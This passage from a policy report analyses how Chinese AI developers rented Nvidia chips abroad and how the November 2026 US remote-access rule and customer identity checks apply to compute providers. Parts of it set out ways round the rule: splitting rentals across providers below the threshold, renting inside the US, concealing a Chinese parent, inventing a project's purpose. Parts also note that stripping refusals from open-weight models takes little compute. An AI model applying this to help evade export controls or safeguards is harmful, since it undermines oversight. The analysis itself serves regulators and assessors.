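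Several providers offer 256 to 512 chips for a few weeks, so a researcher turned away by one can normally go to another. In a shortage like that of early 2026, though, losing one provider could delay a project by months. A ban on all short rentals would hurt this group most, because frontier developers and most of the barred developers have leases that run for years.

### Barred developers that rent abroad

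Until the United States moved to restrict remote access in November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in another country. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times article, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asia, typically in data centres leased from non-Chinese owners. The practice had grown steadily since April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China.

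**INF Tech** is a small and fairly clear case. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips to a data centre in Jakarta. Nvidia had sold them to Aivres, a Californian server maker, which sold 32 racks of them to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat's customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that planned to train models for finance and scientific work such as drug discovery. INF Tech said it did no military research and followed US export rules, and the deal appeared to be legal at the time.

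**Tencent** reportedly rents on a much larger scale from Datasection, a former marketing software company. ServerNews reports that Datasection paid $272 million for 5,000 B200s for a site near Osaka, then placed a $521 million order for 10,000 B300s for Sydney. The Financial Times' sources say Tencent is the only customer in Osaka and has reserved most of these 15,000 chips for three years. The contract goes through NowNaw, a Tokyo company. Datasection will confirm only that it has a "large customer", and says Nvidia and the US Commerce Department approved its use of the chips. It is unclear which models Tencent trained or ran on them.

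Datasection's first contract was worth $406 million. If that covers 5,000 chips for three years, Tencent pays about $3.10 per GPU-hour. Nebius's on-demand price for the same chip was $8.50 per GPU-hour in October 2026.

**ByteDance** was to get the largest single cluster in these reports. According to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), which summarises the Wall Street Journal, Aolani Cloud was to buy 36,000 B200s from Aivres for ByteDance's research and development. Much of this was still a plan in March 2026, when Aolani said it was operating hardware worth about $100 million, 4% of the planned total.

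The evidence about **Moonshot AI**, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, is thinner. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and was using them in Thailand, probably for training. He also said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot did not comment at the time, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026), which relays reporting by CNBC. The number of chips and the chain of contracts are unknown. "Acquired", the word Kratsios used, could mean that Moonshot rented the servers or that it bought them through somebody else.

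CNBC's sources said Moonshot then looked for Blackwell chips in Europe, and one mentioned clusters of 8,000 or more. Two said Moonshot mainly wanted to run its models for users, and a third knew of some interest in training. None said Moonshot had signed a deal. Providers reportedly wanted 30 to 50% more up front than from other customers, in case a new rule ended the contract early.

Moonshot signed contracts in August to rent 32 servers with B300 chips, as Bloomberg learned from filings with Chinese regulators. At the usual eight chips per server, that is only 256 chips. The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* puts each server's value at 13.5 million yuan, about four and a half times the American price. The servers' location is unclear.

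### Megaspeed and Alibaba

The largest and most disputed case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company. It grew out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud business, in 2023, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Tom's Hardware. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, more than half of them Blackwells. These figures are based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs data and were reported by Thairath Online, citing Bloomberg.

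Much of Megaspeed's business was with Alibaba. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters article, describes 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 worth US$13.3 billion. The supply chain ran from server makers, including Aivres, to Megaspeed and then to Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. One entry is a $2.12 billion refundable deposit for 615 computing systems, and another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips.

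Both entries work out to about $3.45 million per system. Indosat paid about $3.1 million for a rack of 72 chips, so Apex's systems were probably similar racks. If so, the two entries together cover about 76,000 chips, unless the deposit and the order overlap.

Alibaba was also more than an ordinary customer. In June 2024 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged computer equipment to Apex as security for its obligations, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. Culper Research, an investment firm that profits if Nvidia's shares fall, suggests that Alibaba's money paid for Megaspeed's chips. Culper's financial interest is a reason for some caution, but deposits of this size fit its claim. If Culper is right, Megaspeed acted more like a buyer for one customer than a rental company.

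US authorities suspect that Megaspeed helped move chips into China, which is more serious than renting them out. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal inquiry, according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and Apex on its Entity List, so companies now need its approval to send them US exports. According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), the department will probably refuse.

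Four days later, Bloomberg reported that Blackwell equipment had turned up in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed and its founder. But IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* points out that Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted the equipment.

Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and says Apex never diverted chips in breach of US rules. Reuters' documents don't identify who ultimately used the computing power or show any hardware reaching China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba trained models in South-East Asia, but nobody has publicly tied a particular model to Megaspeed's chips.

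Judging a provider depends partly on whether it rents chips or smuggles them, because a provider that rents chips to Alibaba in Malaysia can cut off access later, while one that ships them to Shanghai has sold them permanently.

### Dedicated contracts, not hourly rental

Almost none of this resembles on-demand rental. Tencent reserved its chips for years, and Apex's agreements with Megaspeed run through 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Nanos, Nishball and Patel write in *MegaSpeed* that they couldn't get access to test any of the company's cloud services. A provider of this kind has one customer to investigate, and the customer's size alone should prompt questions.

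Moonshot's 256 chips are the exception in size, since several providers rent clusters that large by the week. Here is how long each of the better-documented rentals would need for a training run, at 40% utilisation and counting a Blackwell chip as two H100s:

| Rental | Chips | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, August contracts | 256 | 19 months | 15 years |
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,300 | 2 months | 21 months |
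| Tencent, Osaka | 5,000 | 29 days | 10 months |
| Tencent, Sydney (first order) | 10,000 | 14 days | 5 months |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 4 days | 40 days |

INF Tech's cluster could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about two months. ByteDance's cluster could repeat Grok 4's training run in under seven months. Moonshot's 256 chips are useful for further training or for running a finished model, but not for pre-training a new Kimi.

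### How far the rentals advanced the renters

Together, the rentals were large compared with the compute Chinese companies owned. Those companies had only about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Megaspeed imported at least 200,000 H100-equivalents, if its non-Blackwell chips were of the H100's generation. If Chinese customers used all of them, Megaspeed alone supplied about a fifth as much compute as Chinese companies owned.

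That doesn't show how much later the same models would have appeared without rental, because the renters had several other ways to get computing power.

Smuggling is the most direct substitute. US officials estimated in mid-2025 that about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). That was fewer than ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, but the estimate now looks low. The US Department of Justice has since charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China, and the FBI puts the value of the alleged sales at billions of dollars. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that US officials suspect Alibaba of being one of the final customers. Each billion dollars would buy over 14,000 chips at ByteDance's price of about $69,000 per chip,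 but smugglers charge more, and Nvidia refuses to repair or support what they sell.

Chinese developers could also use domestic chips, and they increasingly do so to run finished models. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that Huawei's chips matched Nvidia's best in some respects but that Huawei made far fewer. The shortage caused the most trouble when developers ran their models after training. Moonshot apologised for Kimi K2's slowness within days of releasing it, and DeepSeek delayed a model partly to avoid the same problem.

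That fits with CNBC's sources, who said Moonshot wanted chips in Europe mainly to serve users. But renting for this can still speed up training. If Moonshot moves its users to 8,000 chips in Europe, it can train on whatever Nvidia chips were serving those users in China.

Chinese developers also had a legal supply of Nvidia chips, at least in principle. President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to China, but Beijing blocked them at the border to protect its own chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. A Chinese developer that rented abroad was therefore getting around its own government's restrictions as well as America's. The Standard also reports that in October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of a less restricted Nvidia graphics card for over $35 billion.

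DeepSeek is the best evidence that a developer can do without renting compute overseas. The Financial Times' sources said in November 2025 that DeepSeek trained its models in China, and the company estimated that its V4-Pro was only months behind the leaders. However, DeepSeek had built a sizeable Nvidia cluster before the US bans took effect, which a later start-up could not do even if it copied DeepSeek's published methods.

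The alternative to renting may simply be waiting. If the compute needed for a given ability halves about every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then:

months saved ≈ 8 × log₂(largest cluster with rental ÷ largest cluster without it)

This assumes runs of equal length and a home cluster that doesn't grow in the meantime, so it tends to overstate the gain. For a developer that rents a cluster like Tencent's in Sydney, equivalent to 20,000 H100s:

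| Largest cluster at home, in H100s | Time saved |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16 months |
| 10,000 | 8 months |
| 20,000 or more | None for the largest run |

Outsiders don't know which row describes Tencent, but the last seems most likely because Tencent is one of China's richest technology companies and bought chips before the bans. In that case, renting in Sydney would let it train a second model at the same time, run more experiments or serve more users, which would help but probably not save it eight months. Rental may have mattered more to ByteDance, whose Malaysian cluster would add to its largest training run unless it had the equivalent of 72,000 H100s in one place in China. Rental probably mattered most to a company like INF Tech, which had no large stock of its own chips.

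Kimi K3 is even harder to judge. If Kratsios is right on both counts, some of its quality came from Anthropic's model rather than the servers in Thailand.

### Does rental keep foreign developers dependent?

Nvidia defends overseas rental as part of America's lead in AI. Its spokesman told CNBC that the United States can't win the AI race if the world's infrastructure runs on foreign chips. By this argument, a Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips writes its software for them and gives Huawei less money and practice. The chips also stay outside China, held by companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia, so the US government can have them switched off at any time.

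There is some evidence for the second part. Datasection's contract lets it drop its customer if US rules change, and the company expects to lose perhaps a week of business before finding another. Providers also demanded extra money up front from Moonshot, which suggests that they took the threat seriously. Nvidia told data-centre operators in November 2026 to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

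Critics reply that switching off the chips doesn't remove the models already trained on them. Alibaba and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can keep a copy. The shutoff also has to happen quickly. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and blacklisted it more than two years later, but a cluster of the size ByteDance planned could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 40 days. And a provider that has pledged its servers to the customer, as Megaspeed's subsidiary did, may not be free to withdraw them.

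The claim about dependence is even weaker. Huawei has engineers stationed at DeepSeek's headquarters to help move its work onto Chinese chips, and Beijing turned away H200s that Chinese companies could legally have bought. China is building an alternative whether or not its developers can rent. In the meantime, those developers use Chinese chips where they are good enough and rent Nvidia chips for training, where the Chinese ones aren't.

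Still, refusing to rent could backfire if the developer buys smuggled B300s instead, because nobody abroad can switch those chips off. But smuggled B300s sell for several times the normal price, so the developer will get far fewer of them.

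## Applying the US rule on remote access to chips

Since 19 November 2026, many of the overseas rentals that Chinese developers relied on have needed a US licence. The interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* imposed this requirement immediately, but the government may change it after public comments close on 19 January 2027. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued the rule, but according to BIS (2026) the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

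Its central provision, section 744.24, controls rentals through the supply of chips. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in US export rules). A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts renting them to such customers on that scale.

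### Chips and customers

Section 744.24 covers chips such as the H100, Nvidia's Blackwell series and AMD's competing products, along with the servers that contain them and related software and technology. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, but US export rules still apply because the chips depend on American technology. Foreign products with only a small share of American parts are often exempt. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier who knows of a prohibited use can't rely on that exemption here.

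The rule classifies a customer by where the company and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, have their headquarters. Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese, while a French company's subsidiary there doesn't. The listed places are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries at 22, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 besides Macau, so a provider should check the official list.

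A provider also has to consider whom its customers serve. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS applies the rule to access by a company from an unlisted country if that company trains models for a company from a listed country, helps to train them, or supplies models to one. The last condition is very broad. If an Indian start-up trained a model on 1,000 rented H100s in Norway and sold access to a Chinese bank, the Norwegian data centre would need a licence on a literal reading.

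### Adding up the chips

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

Dividing 12 million by this gives 757.96, so 757 H100s are just below the threshold and 758 are just above it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) works out the equivalents for other chips:

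| Chip | TPP per chip | Smallest number above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The threshold is based on how many chips the customers can use, not how long they use them. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend would put the data centre over the threshold, but one that rents 700 for five years would not.

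Splitting the chips between buildings doesn't necessarily lower the total. BIS adds up the access at "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single system, even if only a digital network connects them. If a provider links its Dublin and Tokyo sites this way and rents 400 H100s at each to the same Chinese company, the total is about 12.7 million TPP. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to listed-country companies from the rest.

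Several customers may also count together. The threshold refers to access by "companies", in the plural, so two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would probably exceed it together. Katten recommends tracking the total for each customer group. A cautious provider would also add those totals together.

How the rule applies is less clear when a customer rents from unrelated providers. A Chinese developer could get 2,100 H100s by renting 700 from each of three providers, with each provider below the threshold. If the developer then used DiLoCo to train one model across all three sites, someone could argue that the sites had become linked. But the licence requirement depends on knowledge, and the providers might not know about each other.

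### What fits below the threshold

At 40% utilisation, a cluster right at the threshold delivers this much computing in 90 days:

758 chips × 2,160 hours × 1.44 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That would cost about $4.9 million at $3 per GPU-hour. A customer could keep the cluster for longer, so here is how long it would need for some of the training runs in the earlier estimates:

| Training run | FLOP | Time at the threshold |
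|---|---|---|
| Biological model at the 2023 reporting threshold | 10²³ | 4 days |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 12 weeks |
| DeepSeek-V3 (pre-training) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 to 6 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 52 years |

The threshold therefore rules out training a frontier model but not a fairly strong one. A barred developer as skilled as DeepSeek could train a model like V4.1-Flash in about half a year without its provider crossing the threshold. DeepSeek says that model is not far behind the leading ones. The developer would need more time or more chips for experiments and failed runs, and few barred developers are that skilled.

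Further training of an open-weight model fits easily. MiniMax improved its M1 model's reasoning with 512 H800s, which total 8.1 million TPP. Removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of that computing power.

The threshold will also become less strict as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, then by late 2027 a developer with hardware at the threshold could do in 90 days what takes 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. To keep the rule as strict as it is now, BIS would have to lower the threshold to the equivalent of about 270 H100s.

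Newer chips partly offset this. A B300 counts for 3.4 times as much TPP as an H100, but by VentureBeat's comparison it is only about twice as fast. This is probably because TPP reflects a chip's best result in any number format, and the B300 is strongest in 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use more for running models than for training them. Moonshot's 256 rented B300s come to 13.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold, even though they would need 19 months for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

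### A second test for smaller data centres

Chips may need a licence even if the data centre stays below 12 million TPP. BIS says that an older control, section 744.23, already requires one if a listed-country company buys the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely uses more than 50% of the data centre's total computing. Neither Holland & Knight nor Katten mentions a minimum size for the 50% test, so it could apply to a data centre with very few chips.

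These examples assume that all the chips are H100s outside the United States:

| Size of data centre | Chips rented to listed-country companies | Above 12 million TPP? | More than 50%, if one company rents them all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 700 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 600 | No | Yes |

Nvidia's 51% condition for data-centre operators resembles the second test, but meeting it doesn't satisfy the rule. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could meet Nvidia's condition while renting 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, but those chips total about 78 million TPP, more than six times the threshold in section 744.24.

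### What suppliers and providers must find out

A supplier can't avoid the rule by declining to ask questions. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Before a company ships chips or servers to a foreign data centre, BIS expects it to:

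1. Get information about the checks the data centre makes on its own customers, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly.
2. Keep that information and be able to give it to BIS.
3. Resolve any refusal or failure to answer before shipping. Otherwise BIS will presume that the supplier knew about a prohibited use.
4. If it ships without a licence, tell the buyer that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS's permission.

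The third step gives providers a strong reason to check their customers, because a neocloud that can't show who uses its servers may be unable to buy more.

The requirement also applies to providers. WilmerHale explains that it covers anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, even if somebody else imported it. Suppose a Norwegian provider has rented 2,000 H100s to German companies for a year and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to ByteDance. BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer", so the provider needs a licence.

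The rule is hard to apply to marketplaces. A Chinese developer might rent one machine with eight H100s from each of 100 owners, for a total of 12.7 million TPP. The owners possess the hardware, but perhaps only the marketplace knows the total. Whether the machines count as linked presumably depends on how the marketplace connects them.

### Existing services and new destinations

A data centre that was already renting more than the threshold amount to listed-country companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. An operator that continues without one after that date may "face future export restrictions", in wording that Morrison Foerster quotes.

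WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't identify the existing prohibition that these licences would overcome. The threat still matters in practice, because a provider that ignores the deadline may be unable to get its next shipment of chips.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the provider receiving them has no Chinese customers. BIS sees a higher risk of smuggling in these countries. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. In the first five countries, recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

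A Malaysian neocloud that rents only to Japanese companies therefore needs a licence for its next batch of GPUs, while AWS can equip a nearby data centre without one. This favours American providers, although AWS would still need a licence under section 744.24 if it rented more than 12 million TPP there to listed-country companies.

### The exception for recommender systems

A data centre doesn't need a section 744.24 licence for computing that customers use only for a "commercial recommender system". Shops and social networks use such systems to choose which products or posts to show people. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the amount of TPP and the checks it made.

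The exception applies only if the system does nothing except rank, filter or suggest. A customer that used the chips to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night would not qualify. The provider would need some way to detect the training, since the chips and the customer's name would be the same for both uses.

BIS also contradicts itself about the exception. Katten notes that the preamble, which explains the rule, gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, but the rule itself exempts them. Katten advises companies to confirm the exception is available before relying on it.

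### What the rule leaves out

The largest omission is **data centres in the United States**, because Section 744.24 applies only to exports and to transfers abroad. National Law Review's lawyers interpret the text to mean that a Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without anyone needing a licence under this section. An American provider's data centre in Ireland is different because its chips were exported.

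Other export rules may still apply in particular cases. A BIS policy statement of May 2025 covers sales of chips or services to rental providers, wherever they are, to train models for Chinese companies. BIS called such sales a warning sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A supplier that sees a warning sign must investigate, but this is weaker than requiring a licence for every large rental.

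The rule also doesn't cover customers from unlisted countries unless they work for or supply a company from a listed country. Because BIS considers where the customer's parent company has its headquarters and not what the model could do, an American or Indian developer can rent 100,000 H100s without running any safety tests.

Small rentals are mostly exempt too, unless one company from a listed country uses more than half of the data centre. Neither test is likely to hinder someone who wants to retrain an open-weight model for biological misuse.

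BIS has also given up a direct control on models. The Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. It set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, and it restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally abolished it.

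The old framework was stricter in most respects, but it would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP of chips (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. The new threshold for remote access is less than half of that, although it counts access by listed-country companies rather than purchases by anyone.

### Did BIS already have the power?

BIS claims that much of this was illegal before November 2026 under a control it issued in October 2023. That control required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country. It took effect in November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). In the preamble to the new rule, BIS says the control "is not, and has never been limited only to" cases where such a company receives the chips. BIS now says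 the chips were "for" a Chinese company all along if that company was the main remote user.

The wording gives BIS a reasonable argument. If a provider in Malaysia orders 36,000 chips because ByteDance has agreed to rent them all, most people would say it bought the chips for ByteDance. US export rules have also long treated some changes in how a company abroad uses a product as a transfer that may need a licence.

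BIS's earlier statements make the argument harder to accept. It had advised companies that selling computing capacity was not an export. In October 2023 it wrote that it was "concerned" China might use rented computing to get around the 2022 US rules and was still considering how to respond. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* takes this as an admission that those rules didn't cover rentals like these. BIS made the remark in the document that introduced the control it now relies on, which suggests it didn't think the new control covered such rentals either.

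BIS moved part of the 2023 control into the AI Diffusion Rule and then stopped enforcing that rule, which left companies unsure whether the older requirement still applied. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said that it did, because the requirement was older than the rule. The guidance clarified which companies needed licences to receive chips, but not whether renting chips was enough to make them "for" a Chinese company.

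BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the government restrict foreign adversaries' use of AI chips through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed Congress to grant it this authority. BIS's support for the bill is some evidence against the claim that it already had the power, though an agency might seek explicit authority just to avoid lawsuits. The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law by 18 November 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

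The answer matters most for past rentals. BIS urges companies that broke the older control to report themselves, so a provider that rented to Alibaba on its lawyers' advice must decide whether to report a deal that may have been legal. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about these deals "contestable". Lawyers writing in the National Law Review object that BIS has made the prohibition retroactive.

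BIS has a stronger legal position on new chip sales, because it has long required licences for products based on how the buyer will use them. A court could reject BIS's account of the past and still let it stop a supplier from shipping chips to a data centre that will rent them to ByteDance.

### Licensing and enforcement

The rule's effect depends partly on how many licences BIS grants. BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case, without presuming that it will refuse them. It could therefore allow most large rentals to continue, or stop nearly all of them, without amending the rule.

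BIS already treats similar export requests differently depending on where the chips will go. In January 2026 it replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chip exports from the United States to China, if the exporter meets certain conditions. The change covers chips with less than 21,000 TPP and limited memory bandwidth, such as the H200. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations elsewhere (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese company is therefore more likely to get permission to receive H200s in Shanghai than at its own data centre in Norway, although US authorities would probably find the Norwegian one easier to inspect.

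The best argument that BIS can enforce the new rule is its leverage over chip suppliers. A few companies sell nearly all the chips, and each has a lot to lose by breaking export rules. They can demand answers from hundreds of data centres that US officials could never inspect themselves. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS may respond by restricting imports, adding licence requirements or putting the foreign companies involved on its Entity List.

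Some early evidence suggests that the threat works. Asian data centres began looking for American customers before BIS had time to punish anyone under the new section, so they were presumably responding to the warning alone.

The law firms that criticize the rule mostly object to the uncertainty and the cost of compliance. WilmerHale considers the threshold "notably low" and expects it to catch more companies than the AI Diffusion Rule would have. Morrison Foerster encourages companies to send BIS comments on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. If BIS loosens either one, a provider's position under the rule could change even if its business stays the same.

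The rule is also weak because suppliers depend on what data centres tell them. A provider can give an honest but wrong answer if a customer hides its Chinese parent, and a dishonest provider can lie. Government agencies may also disagree about how strictly to enforce the rule. BIS said that other parts of the government wrote it, which WilmerHale sees as evidence of a split between agencies. BIS now has to judge the licence applications and investigate violations, and it took more than two years to blacklist Megaspeed after opening an investigation.

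## Checking who the customer is and who owns it

Before a supplier ships more chips to a provider, it will ask who uses the provider's data centre, and the provider can answer only if it has asked its own customers. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. Banks have used these checks for decades to catch money launderers.

These checks matter only if the provider would turn a customer away because of what they reveal. The European providers that reportedly wanted a larger deposit from Moonshot knew who they were dealing with, and Datasection presumably knows who its "large customer" is. Identity checks are more useful against customers who hide who they are.

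### The steps of an identity check

Suppose a Singapore company that nobody at the provider has heard of wants 512 H100s for three months, an order worth about $3.3 million at $3 per GPU-hour. The provider could check the following (the amounts of effort are rough guesses):

| What to check | What it can catch | Effort | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal name and registration | A company that doesn't exist | Minutes | A shell company exists on paper but has no real business |
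| People in control | Someone signing without the company's authority | Minutes | Stolen documents, or a director who fronts for someone else |
| Owners and ultimate parent | A barred company behind a harmless-looking subsidiary | Minutes to days | Long chains of ownership across several countries |
| Source of payment | A payer who isn't the customer | Mostly automatic | Stolen cards, or money that passes through a third party |
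| Sanctions and export lists | A person or company the government has already named | Seconds, plus time to clear false matches | A new name or a new company |
| Purpose | A project that doesn't fit the order | An hour or so of an engineer's time | The customer lies |
| Resale | A hidden user behind the customer | Reading the reseller's contract and its own checks | The reseller checks badly or not at all |

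BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule for cloud companies, estimated that identifying a customer, verifying its identity and keeping the records would take 20 minutes on average. If staff cost $100 an hour, that is about $33, which is trivial beside a $3.3 million order but more than twice the price of renting one H100 for five hours. The average is also a poor guide to hard cases, such as an owner hidden behind companies in four countries.

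**Registration** proves very little, because shell companies are easy to get. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies. In nearly half of the replies, the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity document at all. Many countries have tightened their rules since then, but a certificate of registration still doesn't show who is behind a company.

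Checking **ownership** is the most important step for finding barred developers, but the usual test can miss them. Under the 2024 proposal, a "beneficial owner" is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. If five people own 20% each, none of them counts through ownership alone. A large publicly traded company may also have no individual who owns 25%. A provider that asked only about individuals could investigate a Singapore subsidiary and never record that its parent company is in China. The provider needs to ask separately where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, because the November 2026 rule depends on that location.

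A rental company will generally have to get ownership records from the customer, because government records are only a partial substitute. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, built its database of company owners for government agencies and banks. Its revised reporting requirement took effect on 14 August 2026, according to *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*, a list from NASCUS, the association of American state credit union regulators.

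**Payment** by bank transfer gives the provider some reassurance, because a bank has already checked the account holder. Cryptocurrency gives less. FinCEN and four other regulators proposed in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) that companies issuing stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, identify their customers as banks do. Even if the regulators adopt the proposal, an issuer may know who bought tokens directly from it but not who received them later.

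**Screening against government lists** is quick and cheap, but it finds only customers that a government has already listed. A search of the Entity List would not have found Megaspeed for more than two years after the Commerce Department began investigating the company.

**The stated purpose** is useful because a provider can compare it with the size of the order. Suppose a customer says it is training a model like the university group's 7-billion-parameter one, which takes about 29,000 GPU-hours, but wants 2,000 H100s for six months. That is about 8.7 million GPU-hours, or 300 times as much. Experiments and failed runs can easily multiply a project's needs by ten, but a 300-fold gap needs an explanation. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, gives this kind of mismatch as an example of what a cloud provider might report to the government.

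A customer can still invent a plausible purpose. Someone who wants to retrain a model for biological misuse could describe a drug-discovery project of the same size, and a passport check wouldn't expose the lie.

**Resale** puts another company between the provider and the user. INF Tech got its chips through Indosat, and Tencent's contract in Osaka goes through NowNaw. A provider can require a reseller to name its users, apply the same checks to them and forbid them from reselling. The provider must still trust the reseller to comply, unless the contract lets it inspect the reseller's records.

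Someone who steals an account gets around all seven steps. A thief who takes over a university's account benefits from the university's good record, because the provider checked the university when the account opened. Secure logins help, as does repeating part of the check when a small customer suddenly orders a large cluster.

### What providers do now

Customers of the general clouds usually open accounts online. In 2021, cloud companies and others told the Commerce Department that providers did not all collect the same data from new customers, though they normally required an email address and a payment method. *RepliBench*, a set of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, simulates signing up for AWS with email and text-message verification. Those two steps show that the applicant controls an inbox and a phone, but not who owns the applicant's company.

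How other companies sell suggests how much contact they have with customers. A hardware owner on Vast.ai may know little about who is using their machine. A customer can spend about $1,000 an hour on Together AI's self-service clusters. SF Compute's staff at least talk to customers who want large deals, and CoreWeave's lenders care a great deal about who its customers are.

Sales staff and lenders mainly want to know whether the customer will pay, so talking to a sales team doesn't replace an identity check. Alibaba or Tencent would reassure them more easily than a start-up such as Arcee.

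These arrangements don't show which documents AWS and the other four companies ask for, whether they trace a corporate customer to its ultimate parent, or how often they turn customers away, so an assessor has to ask them. It would help to see the completed file for one recent large customer, with the names removed, because a written policy doesn't show whether staff follow it.

### The 2024 proposal for American cloud companies

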